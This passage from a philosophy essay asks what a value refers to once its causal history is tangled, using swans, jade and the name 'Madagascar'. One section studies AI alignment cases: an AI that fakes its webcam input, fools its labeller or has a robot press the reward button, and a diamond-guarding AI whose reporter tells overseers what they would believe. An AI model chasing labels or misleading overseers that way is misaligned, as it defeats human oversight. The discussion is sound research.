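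The clause helps less with Ines's birds. Being a mute swan and being a swan both help to explain the long neck and the webbed feet, and her grandfather's duck was neither, so the contrast with it doesn't decide between them. Stanford and Kitcher write of "the inner constitution" as if there were only one, but ten birds of the same species share at least two.

Hybrid theories also face a regress, because the category word must get its own reference somehow. If "animal" got its reference with the help of another category word, that word's reference needs explaining too, and if "animal" got it by contact alone, then contact alone is sometimes enough. Reinikainen raises this objection and adds that children learn "dog" before "animal", which is the wrong order if a learner needs the broader word first. Devitt and Sterelny later proposed to stop the regress in perception, an approach Jutronić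 considers the most promising of all. They suggest that a person who sees a rabbit is in a perceptual state whose biological function is to represent rabbits, so a word grounded through that state refers to rabbits and not to mammals. This may work for animals that mattered to human ancestors, but it is doubtful that any state of Ines's visual system has the function of representing mute swans as distinct from other swans.

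Douglas considers a sceptic who goes further and reinterprets the namer's category, so that by "individual" she meant something that is one person until 2006 and a different person afterwards. Douglas replies that other speakers would not accept such a use, and that their refusal keeps the meanings of category words fixed. That may work for public words, but other people can't settle what someone loves in this way.

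### Explaining the whiskers

Reinikainen tries to do without the category, borrowing from recent work on the metaphysics of kinds the idea that some properties of a thing explain most of the others. Suppose someone sees a cat for the first time and notices its whiskers, its hunting and its cuteness. Being a cat, which is largely a matter of genes and ancestry, explains these features and why they occur together, but having whiskers does not explain why it is a cat. Being a mammal explains only some of the features. The word "cat" attaches to cats because only being a cat explains the great majority of what the speaker saw. A word for a broader kind needs more varied samples. Someone who sees animals as different as cats, wasps and jellyfish can introduce a word for animals, since being an animal explains the features they share.

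This is the best of the purely causal answers, because it excludes kinds that are too broad without relying on foils or on anything in the speaker's head except perceptions. But it seems to favour kinds that are too narrow. If the first cat anyone named had been a Persian, being a Persian would explain everything that being a cat explains, plus its long coat and flat face, so "cat" would be a word for Persians. Ines's birds had orange bills with a black knob at the base, a feature of mute swans but not of swans in general, so on this account she loves mute swans. The black swan at the zoo would have to widen her love after the fact. Reinikainen defines the crucial property as one that explains the vast majority of the perceived features, and being a Persian and being a cat might both meet that standard, which would leave a tie. Reinikainen concedes that there might be more than one such property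 and leaves the matter for later study.

Reinikainen also restricts the account to observable kinds, such as elephants, gold and water, so it does not cover highly theoretical terms like "electron". The account does not solve the puzzle about slices and wholes, because a brief slice of a cat would have the same effects on the observer as the whole cat.

### When the category is false

Suppose ornithologists coin the name "Key sparrow" for what seems to be a new kind of sparrow in the Florida Keys. Later they find that every specimen was a sophisticated mechanical model planted by a birdwatcher. Amie Thomasson, who invented the case and defends a hybrid theory, thinks we would say that there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists failed to name a bird but accidentally named a kind of machine.

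Which theory is right matters little for the word, since the ornithologists can drop the name or keep it, but it matters more for a value. Suppose Ray has given half his savings to protect the Key sparrow. On the hybrid theory his value has no object, because the sparrows were named as birds and none that anyone had seen was a bird. On Reinikainen's theory his value was always about the machines, and he would have some reason to pay for their batteries. Ray would surely say that he had given the money for living creatures and that there weren't any. Here the hybrid theory seems right about what he valued, even though it leaves his value without an object.

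The hybrid theory seems wrong, though, about a woman who learns that the cat she has lived with for fifteen years is a robot. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we would say that cats were not animals, not that there had never been any cats. The theory's consequence for the woman's own cat is even stranger. If she named it "Nana" while thinking of it as an animal, the theory implies that the name never referred to anything and that she loved nothing for fifteen years. She might be horrified, or she might go on loving the creature on her lap, but in either case her feelings were about something. A mistake about category seems to matter much less when someone values an individual than it does for Ray, who valued a kind he had never held.

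The hybrid theorist could require only a weaker category for "Nana", such as "material object", which is true of a robot. But a weaker category excludes fewer rivals, and "material object" applies to both a cat and its collar. Each condition added to help pick out a single object is also one that the object might fail to meet, which would leave the value without an object.

### Jade

People have prized jade for thousands of years, and in 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the name covered two minerals. Nephrite is a silicate rich in calcium and magnesium, and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both are tough, can be green, and take a soft polish. Putnam mentioned the case in 1975, and *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same* (Hacking, 2007) notes that Joseph LaPorte later examined it more closely and based new criticisms of Putnam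 on it.

Suppose Hui learned to love jade from six pieces her mother left her, and a laboratory finds that four are nephrite and two are jadeite. She wants to add to the collection. What should she now value?

On Miller's formula, the object of her love depends on what she learned to recognise from the six pieces. She learned to tell jade from glass and soapstone, but not nephrite from jadeite, so she does not love either mineral alone. She loves jade in the wide sense if that is a kind with its own causal powers. Otherwise, the formula gives no object for her love.

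Deutsch's test does no better. If one of the nephrite bangles had been jadeite of the same colour, she would have loved it as much, so its being nephrite was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, it was irrelevant that the jadeite pieces were jadeite. The properties that pass the test are the colour, the polish and, above all, the fact that the pieces were her mother's. If she follows these, she would be satisfied with a good imitation in a shop, as long as it had been her mother's.

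Stanford and Kitcher's theory has a stricter result, which is that "jade" has no referent if basalt is among the foils. Jadeite and nephrite do share some inner structure, since both contain long chains of silicon and oxygen atoms, single in jadeite and double in nephrite. Soapstone lacks these chains because its silicon and oxygen form sheets. But augite, a dark mineral found in ordinary basalt, also contains such chains, and people don't mistake basalt for jade. With basalt among the foils, no constitution is common to all six pieces and absent from all the foils. The people who introduced the word wrongly assumed that there was one, which is why it has no referent. Hui's value then has no object unless she grounds it again in one mineral or the other.

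On Devitt and Sterelny's version, the result depends on how the people who grounded her concept categorized the pieces. If they thought of them as ornamental stones, the category was true of all six, and the value can cover both minerals. If they thought of them as a single mineral, the category was false, and she is in the same position as Ray. Most people who name a stone have probably never decided between these categories.

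Reinikainen's theory also calls for one property that explains the features Hui noticed, and each mineral explains only the features of its own pieces. But the theory allows kinds of artefact, whose members share a maker, design, function and material. If the six pieces came from one carving tradition, that tradition may explain more of what she saw than either mineral does, and she would love a kind of carved object, not rough jade from a river bed.

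On another theory, the value partly covers both minerals. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities that physicists later distinguished, and by analogy Hui's concept would refer partly to nephrite and partly to jadeite. Iikawa and Sasaki object that if ignorance of the difference is enough to divide reference, then English speakers in the sixteenth century referred partly to water and partly to XYZ. The objection is fair for water, since there was no XYZ on Earth to refer to, but Hui had contact with both minerals. Partial reference therefore seems a fair account of her case, though it doesn't tell her what to buy.

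People declared that there were two kinds of jade, which is one of the courses Kripke allowed for a mixed sample. Schloeder argues that people who make such a declaration need not be reporting something that was true all along, citing the history of lead. By 1913 chemists had found substances that differed in weight but that no chemical method could separate. Frederick Soddy reckoned that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty of them. One, then called Radium G, was inseparable from lead but had a calculated atomic weight of 206.0, compared with 207.1 for lead in the tables. Soddy wrote that it should be lead, while his colleague Alexander Russell had thought it a different element that could not be separated from lead. Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade, then settled on calling such substances isotopes of one element. Schloeder finds no trace of a debate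 about what lead really was, and concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" had not settled the question.

The journals' silence is weak evidence by itself, since chemists may have had an answer available without caring to look for it. Schloeder replies that if there had been a fact about whether Radium G was lead, chemists should have tried to discover it instead of choosing what was convenient. The same holds for the diamond maker and its crystal of carbon-14. The stones on the engineers' bench were almost entirely carbon-12, so contact with them doesn't show whether the goal was about carbon or about that isotope. The agent could adopt the chemists' convention, but chemists adopted it to keep the periodic table simple, which is no evidence about what the agent's goal was.

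Iikawa and Sasaki propose that later theorists settle what earlier speakers referred to. On that view, what Hui's great-grandmother loved in 1850 depended on what mineralogists did in 1863 and afterwards. It is just about believable that mineralogists she had never heard of settled what her word referred to, but much harder to believe that they decided what she had loved.

Hacking points out that for Putnam, two samples are the same liquid when they agree in their important physical properties, and which properties are important depends on people's interests. When asked whether a single isotope of iron is the same substance as the natural mixture, Putnam replied that it may depend on our interests. On this view, if Hui loves jade for its toughness and its feel in the hand, she loves both jadeite and nephrite. If she loves it as the stone that Chinese carvers made into ritual objects in antiquity,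 she loves nephrite, since jadeite reached China in quantity only in the eighteenth century. But then her reasons for valuing jade pick out the object, whereas the causal rule was supposed to pick it out from the history alone.

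## Which link in the causal chain does the value attach to?

The causal chain from the ten swans to Ines's love of them includes the light from the birds, the images on her retinas, her grandfather's judgement and the word he said. All of these pass the counterfactual test, since she would not have acquired the concept in the dark or if he had kept quiet. The causal rule alone therefore leaves open whether her value is about birds, patterns of light or her grandfather's opinions.

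The qua problem is different, because it arises even when everyone agrees that the relevant cause is the bird. "Mute swan", "swan" and "bird" are all true of one animal, whereas the animal, the light and the spoken word are separate things. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, draw the two problems as crossing lines. On the horizontal line each item causes the next, as a swan causes an image on the retina and the image causes a state of the brain. On the vertical line each claim entails the next, so a mute swan must be a swan, and a swan must be a swan or a goose. Philosophers call the problem of choosing along the horizontal line the distality problem, from "distal", meaning far away.

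A value attached to the wrong property often still does some good, since someone who protects all waterfowl also protects swans. But if it is attached to the wrong link in the causal chain, it can miss completely, as the diamond maker's would if it were about image files. The object isn't always the right link, since a man who loves the sound of a certain cello on old recordings may not care what happened to the cello.

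### From the farm to the button

Suppose that people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. In an example by the AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), they teach it what they mean by showing it cases. One person sets objects on the pedestal. Another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there, and each press labels the scene as an instance of the goal. The causes of a label run roughly like this:

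strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → the labeller sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The AI sees only the webcam's pixels, which are another effect of the strawberry. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Yudkowsky separates a goal about those pixels from a goal about what caused them. An AI could satisfy the first goal by holding a picture of a strawberry up to its webcam, but to satisfy the second it would have to change something in the room. According to Yudkowsky, it was an open problem to build even a small system that would still pursue the object when it could fake its input and learn concepts at any level of its causal model.

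Even if the value doesn't attach to the pixels, it could attach to another link in the chain, because the labeller and her button are also part of the world outside the AI. Several concepts fit the training cases about as well as "strawberry" does, including "thing that came from a strawberry farm", "thing that makes the labeller think she sees a strawberry" and "whatever leads to a press of the button". An AI could satisfy the second by making a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, and the third by using a small robot to press the button.

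According to Yudkowsky, a capable learner will find that concepts further down the chain fit the labels better. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Strawberries, farms and her judgement don't explain that label, but a concept of what puts force on the button fits it. Strawberries affect the labels only through the labeller and the button, so that concept also fits the labels that strawberries cause.

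Probability theory gives the same result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the labeller presses the button 99 per cent of the time when she thinks she sees a strawberry and 1 per cent of the time when she doesn't, and that a real strawberry makes her think so 95 per cent of the time. The probability of a press is then 0.99 given that she thinks she sees a strawberry, and 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941 given a real one. As long as the strawberry affects the button only through her judgement, it can never predict a press better than her judgement does. Philosophers say that the nearer cause screens off the farther one. If a concept were about whichever cause made it most probable, it would always be about something close to the end of the chain.

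In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight theories on which a belief's causes and their probabilities alone determine what it is about, together with 240 combinations of them. They asked whether any set of probabilities would make each theory give the right answer. Some theories could pick "dog" over "dog or distant fox", which is a choice of property, and some could pick the dog over its image on the retina, which is a choice of link in the causal chain, but none could do both. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián also find that theories of this kind pick out the wrong link, and they attribute this to the reliance on information alone.

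Foils don't help here as they did with Ines's duck. To rule out "thing that looks like a strawberry to the labeller", someone would have to show the labeller something that looks like a strawberry to her and get a "no". She would say "no" only by accident, or because she had learned something that made it stop looking like a strawberry to her. Adding a second person with an override button only makes the chain longer, since the AI could fool that person too. If the AI runs its own test by putting a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the labeller presses the button, and the result supports the wrong concept.

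### Counting the exceptions

A learner need not insist on a perfect fit, however. It could put up with a few exceptions for the sake of a simpler concept. One way to make this exact is to measure the length of a full description of the labels, which consists of a statement of the concept and a list of the cases it gets wrong. If *L*(*C*) is the number of bits it takes to specify concept *C*, and *C* misfits *m* of 1,000 labels, the total is

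*L*(*C*) + log₂(number of ways to choose *m* cases out of 1,000).

In a constructed example with 1,000 labels, the labeller pressed the button for 15 wax strawberries that fooled her, and her finger slipped five times.

| Concept | Labels it misfits | Bits to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 20 | about 138 |
| Looks like a strawberry to the labeller | 5 | about 43 |
| The button was pressed | 0 | 0 |

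"Strawberry" gives the shortest description only if "looks like a strawberry to the labeller" takes at least 95 more bits to specify, and "the button was pressed" at least 138 more. Whether they do depends on what the learner already knows. An AI that knows about fruit but not about people would have to describe human eyesight and habits from scratch, which would take far more than 138 bits. But if it already has a detailed model of people and buttons for other work, and that model has a million parts, it takes about 20 bits to point to any one of them, and "strawberry" loses its advantage. This is why Yudkowsky warns that the trouble may not appear until an AI is well past the level of ability at which people first tested it.

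More labels make the problem worse. With 10,000 labels and the same rate of mistakes, listing the exceptions takes about 1,409, 450 and 0 bits, while the number of bits needed to specify each concept stays the same.

In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober use a similar trade-off, the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. A simple model that allows for some errors often predicts new cases better than a complicated one that accounts for every old case. An observer may therefore have good evidence that a frog's brain state is about flies, even though the frog also enters it when a pellet goes past. Roche and Sober address only this question of evidence and set aside what makes the state about flies. Their method also handles random mistakes better than systematic ones. If the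 five slips were random, a concept adjusted to fit them will predict new labels badly and score worse on the criterion. But the wax strawberries will keep fooling the labeller, so a concept that includes them will predict new labels better than "strawberry" does.

### Two reporters

If the labels contained no mistakes, all three concepts would fit them equally well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows why accurate labels aren't enough, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, people rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the sequence whose footage should get the best rating. Some sequences would leave the diamond safe, but others would replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

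The AI must have some internal trace of the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the footage. So the engineers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will keep answering truthfully in cases people can't follow.

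Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. In their example, the AI and the human each reason with a network of variables joined by probabilities. The AI's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is. The direct translator goes through the AI's points, finds the diamond and converts its position into the human's terms. The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Both reporters give the same answers to every training question, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the people who wrote the training answers made any mistakes, the simulator would have the lower loss because it would copy them.

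The two reporters give different answers once a plan is good enough to fool people. The translator's answers then depend on the diamond, and the simulator's depend on what people would believe about it. If the engineers use those answers to choose plans, the simulator will lead them to protect people's belief that the diamond is there. The training cases don't determine which reporter the engineers get, and Christiano and colleagues look for ways to make training more likely to produce the translator.

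### Blocking the path through the labeller

One way Yudkowsky considers to get an AI to attach its value to the strawberry is to have it stay close to what happened in training. If every strawberry in training came from the same supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand there. This might keep it from building robots that press buttons, but only by limiting what it does, and it doesn't settle what the AI's concept is about.

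The AI could also ask people whether they meant strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. It would have to ask in words, or describe an imaginary case from several angles, because a real trial is always biased towards the end of the chain.

A third approach is to have the AI look for a simple, direct relation between the object and the label, and to forbid it to reason through the labeller or the button. But the AI might still model the labeller indirectly, by arriving at a very complicated property of the object that in effect means "shaped and coloured so that a person with eyes like hers would press the button". Yudkowsky thinks that engineers could perhaps prevent this, for example by capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough.

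In each case, somebody has already decided that the strawberry is the right link, and neither the causal chain nor the statistics determines that choice. The history of a concept could determine it only if something in that history singled out one link, and some philosophers think something does.

### What a frog's eye is for

Their theories are called teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), these theories hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions. A thing's function is usually an effect for which natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured things of its kind. The heart's function is to pump blood, and a damaged heart still has that function even if it can't perform it. In the same way, a frog's brain state can be about food and be wrong when it responds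 to a pellet.

Ruth Millikan works out what a signal or brain state is about from how animals use it. When a beaver smacks the water with its tail, the others dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. A frog's brain state makes it shoot out its tongue, which helped its ancestors only when there was food within reach, so the state is about food. This seems to pick out the fly rather than the light or the retinal image, because only the fly feeds the frog. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions this, because ancestral frogs could catch a fly only if light from it reached their eyes, so the conditions for success also included the light and the image. Millikan needs some ground for leaving them out.

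Karen Neander starts instead from what the frog's visual system responds to. On her theory, a state *R* in such a system is about *C*, and not about some nearer cause, if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing *R* in response to the nearer cause, that was because doing so was a means to producing *R* in response to *C*, and not the other way round.

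The frog responds to the thing in front of it by responding to an image on its retina, and not the other way round. This order picks out the object as the relevant link in the chain. On Neander's account, though, the frog sees something small, dark and moving rather than food, because its eyes can't detect nutrition.

Peter Schulte found a case in which Neander's second condition picks a cause too far back in the chain. Garson retells it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* An insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at the red ones because they need potassium. By Neander's condition, the toad responds to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so its state is about potassium, although Neander wanted such states to be about what the animal can see. Schulte's remedy is to pick the most immediate cause among those that are simple enough.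 Garson replies that the redness and the potassium belong to the same insect, so the choice is between properties and the distality problem doesn't arise. But the potassium also causes the redness, so the problem of choosing a property and the distality problem are harder to separate than Roche and Sober's crossed lines suggest.

Fred Dretske's answer relies on an animal having more than one route to the same thing. He began with bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which pull them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them up into water where they die. It is hard to say whether the bacteria's own magnets have then misrepresented anything, because their function could be to find the mud or just to follow the local magnetic field. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Its inner alarm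 can't be about the sight of a snake, since the sound also sets it off, and it can't be about the sound, since the sight does too. Both routes start with the snake, so the alarm is about the snake.

Someone could still say that the alarm is about "snake-like sight or snake-like sound". Dretske replies that the rat can learn new signs, such as a smell, so the alarm can't be about any fixed list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. Garson answers that the rat's function was to respond to whatever signs its learning picked out, not to a particular list.

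### The latest common cause

We can also apply the idea of several routes to machines. In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists use two sensors to watch the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and notice that the second sensor often fires 100 steps after the first. The cause is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels across the grid. The paper proposes pointing to the glider as the latest common cause of both signals. Requiring a common cause rules out anything inside just one sensor, and requiring the latest one rules out whatever made the glider.

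If two people each press a separate button when they see a strawberry on a pedestal, the latest common cause of their presses is on the pedestal, not in either person's mind. But a wax strawberry that fooled them both would also be a common cause, so the method traces the concept to the object without determining which of the object's properties counts. The Alignment Research Center therefore adds more kinds of evidence, such as the seeds, the stem and the flavour, and looks for whatever normally explains why they occur together. It expects this to count a strawberry that a robot picked in a field and to exclude a laboratory imitation. It would also exclude an atom-for-atom copy, because a copying machine would explain why the copy's features occur together. The centre came to think that this was the right result, but someone who just wanted to eat a strawberry might disagree. The centre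 says it isn't sure the method will work.

### Whose aim counts

Teleosemantics, a theory of what a state represents, gives some odd results when applied to values. Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, creatures that were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spread. On Millikan's theory the state is about the absence of snorf, a result she accepts, while on Neander's theory it is about red. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would rush towards it. A kimu that learned this history might be glad of its luck, but it probably wouldn't conclude that it had loved safety rather than red things.

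Desires also have a causal chain that runs forwards, to their effects. David Papineau holds that a desire is about the effect for which selection favoured it. The desire for food leads to eating, then nutrient uptake, then survival and children, and selection favoured it for all of these. Papineau picks the most immediate effect that belongs to the desire as a whole. It seems right that people who want dinner want to eat, whether or not they care about having children, but critics doubt that Papineau's rule always gives a single answer.

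Demski (2023), in *Teleosemantics!*, states the idea so that it covers artificial agents as well as animals: a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this view, a map is about a city because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the city. The city isn't about the map, although each carries the same amount of information about the other. The view also explains how a blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London can have a detailed and completely wrong picture of his surroundings. His beliefs were meant to fit the streets around him, even if they would fit London better.

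In the strawberry case, Demski's definition gives two answers, because two processes shaped the AI's concept. Training adjusted the AI until its outputs matched the labels, and considered alone, that process optimised the concept to reflect button presses. The designers of the training chose the labels to match strawberries. If their purpose counts, matching the labels was only a means to matching strawberries, and Neander's second condition picks out the strawberry. But an AI that asked what its concept was for could find both aims in its history, and the definition doesn't specify which one to follow.

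## What happens when a concept drifts to something new?

All ten birds that taught Ines about swans were swans, so it makes little difference which of her Sundays the causal rule counts. Other concepts start out being about one thing and end up being about another, although nobody intended the change. Anyone applying the causal rule to such a concept has to choose which part of its history to count. Philosophers call the change a reference shift, and for fifty years their main example in arguing about it has been the name "Madagascar".

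### How the island got its name

Gareth Evans brought the name "Madagascar" into the debate in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), using a story from Isaac Taylor's 1898 book on place names. Taylor wrote that Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors about part of the African mainland, and applied a corrupt form of the mainland name to the great island off the coast. Polo meant to use the word as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did, but it now refers to the island and not to any part of the mainland.

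The actual history of the name is disputed. Polo's book describes an island called Madeigascar, a thousand miles south of Socotra, which has more elephants than any other country and whose people eat no meat except camel. Neither animal is native to Madagascar. In 1892 the explorer Alfred Grandidier traced the name to Mogadishu, on the coast of what is now Somalia, and in 1925 the historian La Roncière answered him with the single word "No". The sinologist Paul Pelliot, in *Notes on Marco Polo*, also concluded that Polo meant Mogadishu. He thought Polo had written something like "Mogedascio" and that a copyist's slip produced the familiar ending. Pelliot reports that Polo's editor Benedetto thought Polo had meant the island and confused it with Mogadishu, since the distance from Socotra fits the island.

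*Madagascar avant Madagascar* (Altomare 2014) shows that the name "Madagascar" reached the island through books and maps. Martin Behaim's globe of 1492 has a Madagascar copied from Polo, with an invented shape, made before any European sailor had seen the real island. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon it on St Lawrence's day in 1500, and the Portuguese called it São Lourenço. In the mid-sixteenth century the Venetian editor Giovanni Battista Ramusio headed Polo's chapter with the great island of Magastar, "now called San Lorenzo", and Mercator's map of 1569 made the same identification. John Burgess's *Madagascar revisited* (2014) traces this history and puts the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth. According to Pelliot, travellers in the early seventeenth century still noted that "Madagascar" was a geographers' name, unknown in the country itself.

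The person who did most to attach the name to the island may have been an editor in Venice, by judging that two names referred to the same place. Meanwhile, the people of Mogadishu kept their own name for the city. If Pelliot is right, the old word survives in two modern names, one for the city and one for the island.

### An unbroken chain to the wrong place

To bring out the difficulty, Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, uses a simplified story. Until the thirteenth century, "Madagascar" names only a part of the mainland. Polo picks the name up, intending to use it as his informants do, but comes to believe that the place is an island, and mapmakers draw one. In 1500 Dias sights a large island where his map shows Madagascar, and he calls it that. (In fact he didn't, since the Portuguese used the saint's name.) At every step the new user intended to keep the old reference,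 which makes each step what Evans called a reference-preserving link. Michaelson states the objection to the causal theory of names as an argument:

1. In some cases an unbroken chain of reference-preserving links leads from a use of a name back to the naming of one thing, and yet that use refers to something else.
2. According to the causal theory, there can be no such cases.
3. Therefore, the causal theory is false.

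The causal rule for values faces the same objection if it attaches a value to whatever originally caused the concept. Under that rule, a person's love for Madagascar today, even after years of studying its lemurs, would be love for a stretch of the Somali coast.

*"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (Sainsbury 2025) rejects the first premise. David Hume and the philosopher David Kaplan share a name only in the sense that their names are spelled alike, and the same goes for the mainland place and the island. Polo tried to join the sailors' practice, failed, and unknowingly started a new name that looked like the old one. No name changed its bearer, because a name in this strict sense is permanently tied to its bearer. *The Same Name* (Sainsbury 2014) had taken the opposite view, that a name's identity depends on its origin and its reference may change.

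The later view removes the contradiction only by requiring that the learner's intention to conform succeed. Michael Dummett had complained in 1973 that this kind of amendment makes the theory trivial. If every speaker in a chain succeeds in referring to what the previous speaker referred to, then the last refers to what the first did, and the chain explains nothing. His example was the word "Tarock", which in Austria names a game played with the Tarot pack and in Germany now names a different game. The Germans may well have changed games without noticing that they were changing what the word referred to.

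Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change* quotes at length Kripke's answer to Dummett, which was that a speaker can have two conflicting intentions. Someone sees Jones raking leaves, mistakes him for Smith, and says "Smith is raking leaves". He generally uses "Smith" for Smith, and will take the remark back if a friend points out the mistake, but on this occasion he also means the man in front of him. If a whole community makes such a mistake and gets into the habit of using the name for the thing in front of them, that habit can override the older intention, and it is then illegitimate to trace the chain back past the change. Kripke admitted that this was vague, and he did not say how common the habit must be or how long it must last.

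Noonan asks why error changed the reference of "Madagascar" but not of "Gödel." A speaker who knows only that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorems still refers to Gödel, even if Schmidt proved them, but speakers who knew only that Madagascar was a great island came to refer to the island. Burgess answers that people who said "Madagascar" after Polo were acquainted with the island, directly or through others, whereas nobody who says "Gödel" has met Schmidt. Noonan replies that the reference could have shifted without acquaintance, as long as people wanted to refer to the thing that fitted their description more than they wanted to conform to earlier speakers. He thinks "Gödel" keeps its reference because its users belong to a community and intend to speak as the others do. The history does not settle the dispute. Ramusio worked from books, which fits Noonan's account, but the books included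 reports from sailors who had been to the island, which is the indirect acquaintance Burgess has in mind.

### Where the information comes from

Evans thought the causal theory put the cause in the wrong place. Its defenders looked for a chain from the original naming to the present use of the word, whereas he looked for one from the thing itself to the information people now associate with the word. On his view, the word refers to the dominant source of that information, the source of most of what matters in it. "Madagascar" refers to the island because the beliefs people associate with the name come mostly from the island, whatever Marco Polo meant by it.

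His general reason was that a word does not get its meaning by one process and keep it by another, so whatever gave the word its meaning has to go on operating, or the meaning can change. Otherwise the original naming would work like a spell. Suppose a man hears people in a pub discussing Louis XIII and joins in. He is talking about the king. Years later he has forgotten the evening and thinks that "Louis" was a basketball player. Evans denies that the man is still talking about the king in any interesting sense. Sainsbury thinks that anyone who learned the name from people who used it for the king refers to the king, whether he knows it or not.

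The source of a person's information need not fit that information. *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives the example of a man who loves one of two identical twins. He could give no description that is true of her but not of her sister, and he loves her because she is the one he met. Evans's theory is therefore still causal, but it does not give a concept's origin special authority.

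In Evans's longest example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old people who remember Turnip mistake the hermit for him, though they would admit the error if they learned the truth. The young villagers learn the name from them and use it for the hermit, and then the old people die. If little information about the youth has survived, the hermit is the dominant source of what the village believes about "Turnip", and the name now refers to him. If the old people passed on many stories about the youth, he may still be the dominant source, in which case the young villagers would agree, on learning the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip.

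On Noonan's reading, Evans thinks that which source is dominant depends wholly on how the users of a name would react if they learned the facts. Noonan objects that a description theorist can say the same about descriptions, and that the dominant ones are those the users would keep. The dominant source would then always be the thing that fits the dominant descriptions, and Evans's theory would be a description theory that mentions causes.

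For values, the problem is more practical. An agent that asks what its old value is now about wants help deciding how to react. Telling it that the value is about whatever it would keep valuing once it knew the facts doesn't help, because it already knows the facts and is still unsure.

### Forty groundings and four hundred

Michael Devitt's reply in *Designation* (1981) keeps more of Kripke's picture and relies on the point that people go on grounding a name long after the christening. His later *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025) describes grounding as a perceptual causal link to an object that is, or was, the speaker's focus. When Dias calls the island "Madagascar", he is expressing two thoughts, one about the mainland, which he inherited with the name, and one about the island, which comes from looking at it. A single remark of that kind is a mistake. If the mistake spreads,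 the new groundings accumulate until they outweigh the old ones. In between, the reference is indeterminate, and Devitt describes this period using the idea of partial reference, which Field had proposed for Newton's "mass".

Suppose traders applied the name to the mainland place 40 times in its presence, and sailors later applied it to the island 400 times. Suppose also that a name refers wholly to one thing once that thing has nine-tenths of the groundings. The counts and the threshold are invented for illustration.

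| Island groundings so far | By first naming | By a simple majority | By partial reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mainland | Mainland | Mainland (91 per cent) |
| 40 | Mainland | A tie | Partly each |
| 100 | Mainland | Island | Partly each (71 per cent island) |
| 400 | Mainland | Island | Island (91 per cent) |

On Field's account of partial reference, a sentence is true if it is true of both candidates and false if it is false of both. With 100 island groundings, "Madagascar has a coast on the Indian Ocean" is true, and "Madagascar is an island" is neither true nor false because it is true of only one candidate. Partial reference does not make a sentence about Madagascar 71 per cent about the island.

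The result depends heavily on the weights. If sailors call at the island 20 times a year, the name shifts after two years under a simple majority. If each old grounding counts three times as much as a new one, the shift takes six years, and if it counts half as much, one year. Michaelson objects that nobody has a principled way of choosing these weights, and that avoiding such schemes was much of the appeal of the causal theory. Description theories also required deciding how much weight to give each description. He also finds it odd that Dias's crew, months after landing and with the name in daily use for the island, would still be saying false things about the mainland.

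Evans looks for the dominant source of people's beliefs, not the object with the most groundings. Suppose that the 400 island groundings were all stops for fresh water, from which the sailors learned only that there was a stream in the bay, while from the 40 mainland groundings they brought back the names of kings, an account of a war and the price of ivory. Most of the groundings would be in the island, but the mainland could still be the dominant source of what people believed about Madagascar, and it would be if they cared more about the kings than the stream.

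He did give one case in which every version of his test, and every sensible count, should give the same answer. Two mothers name their babies, and soon afterwards someone in the hospital swaps the babies by mistake. The man everyone now calls Jack has that name because a woman gave it to the other baby. If she called the first baby Jack ten times before the swap, she would need to use the name only 90 times for the second baby to give him nine-tenths of the groundings. If she used it often, that would take little more than a week.

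Most people would also say that she loves the second baby, the one she fed and sent to school. Under a causal rule that went by the first naming, she would never have loved her son, even after thirty years, and would have loved a stranger in another town all along. That is hard to accept even for someone who thinks she has some duty to the stranger. Here the shift in what she loves looks no worse than the shift in what the name refers to.

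### Letting later events decide

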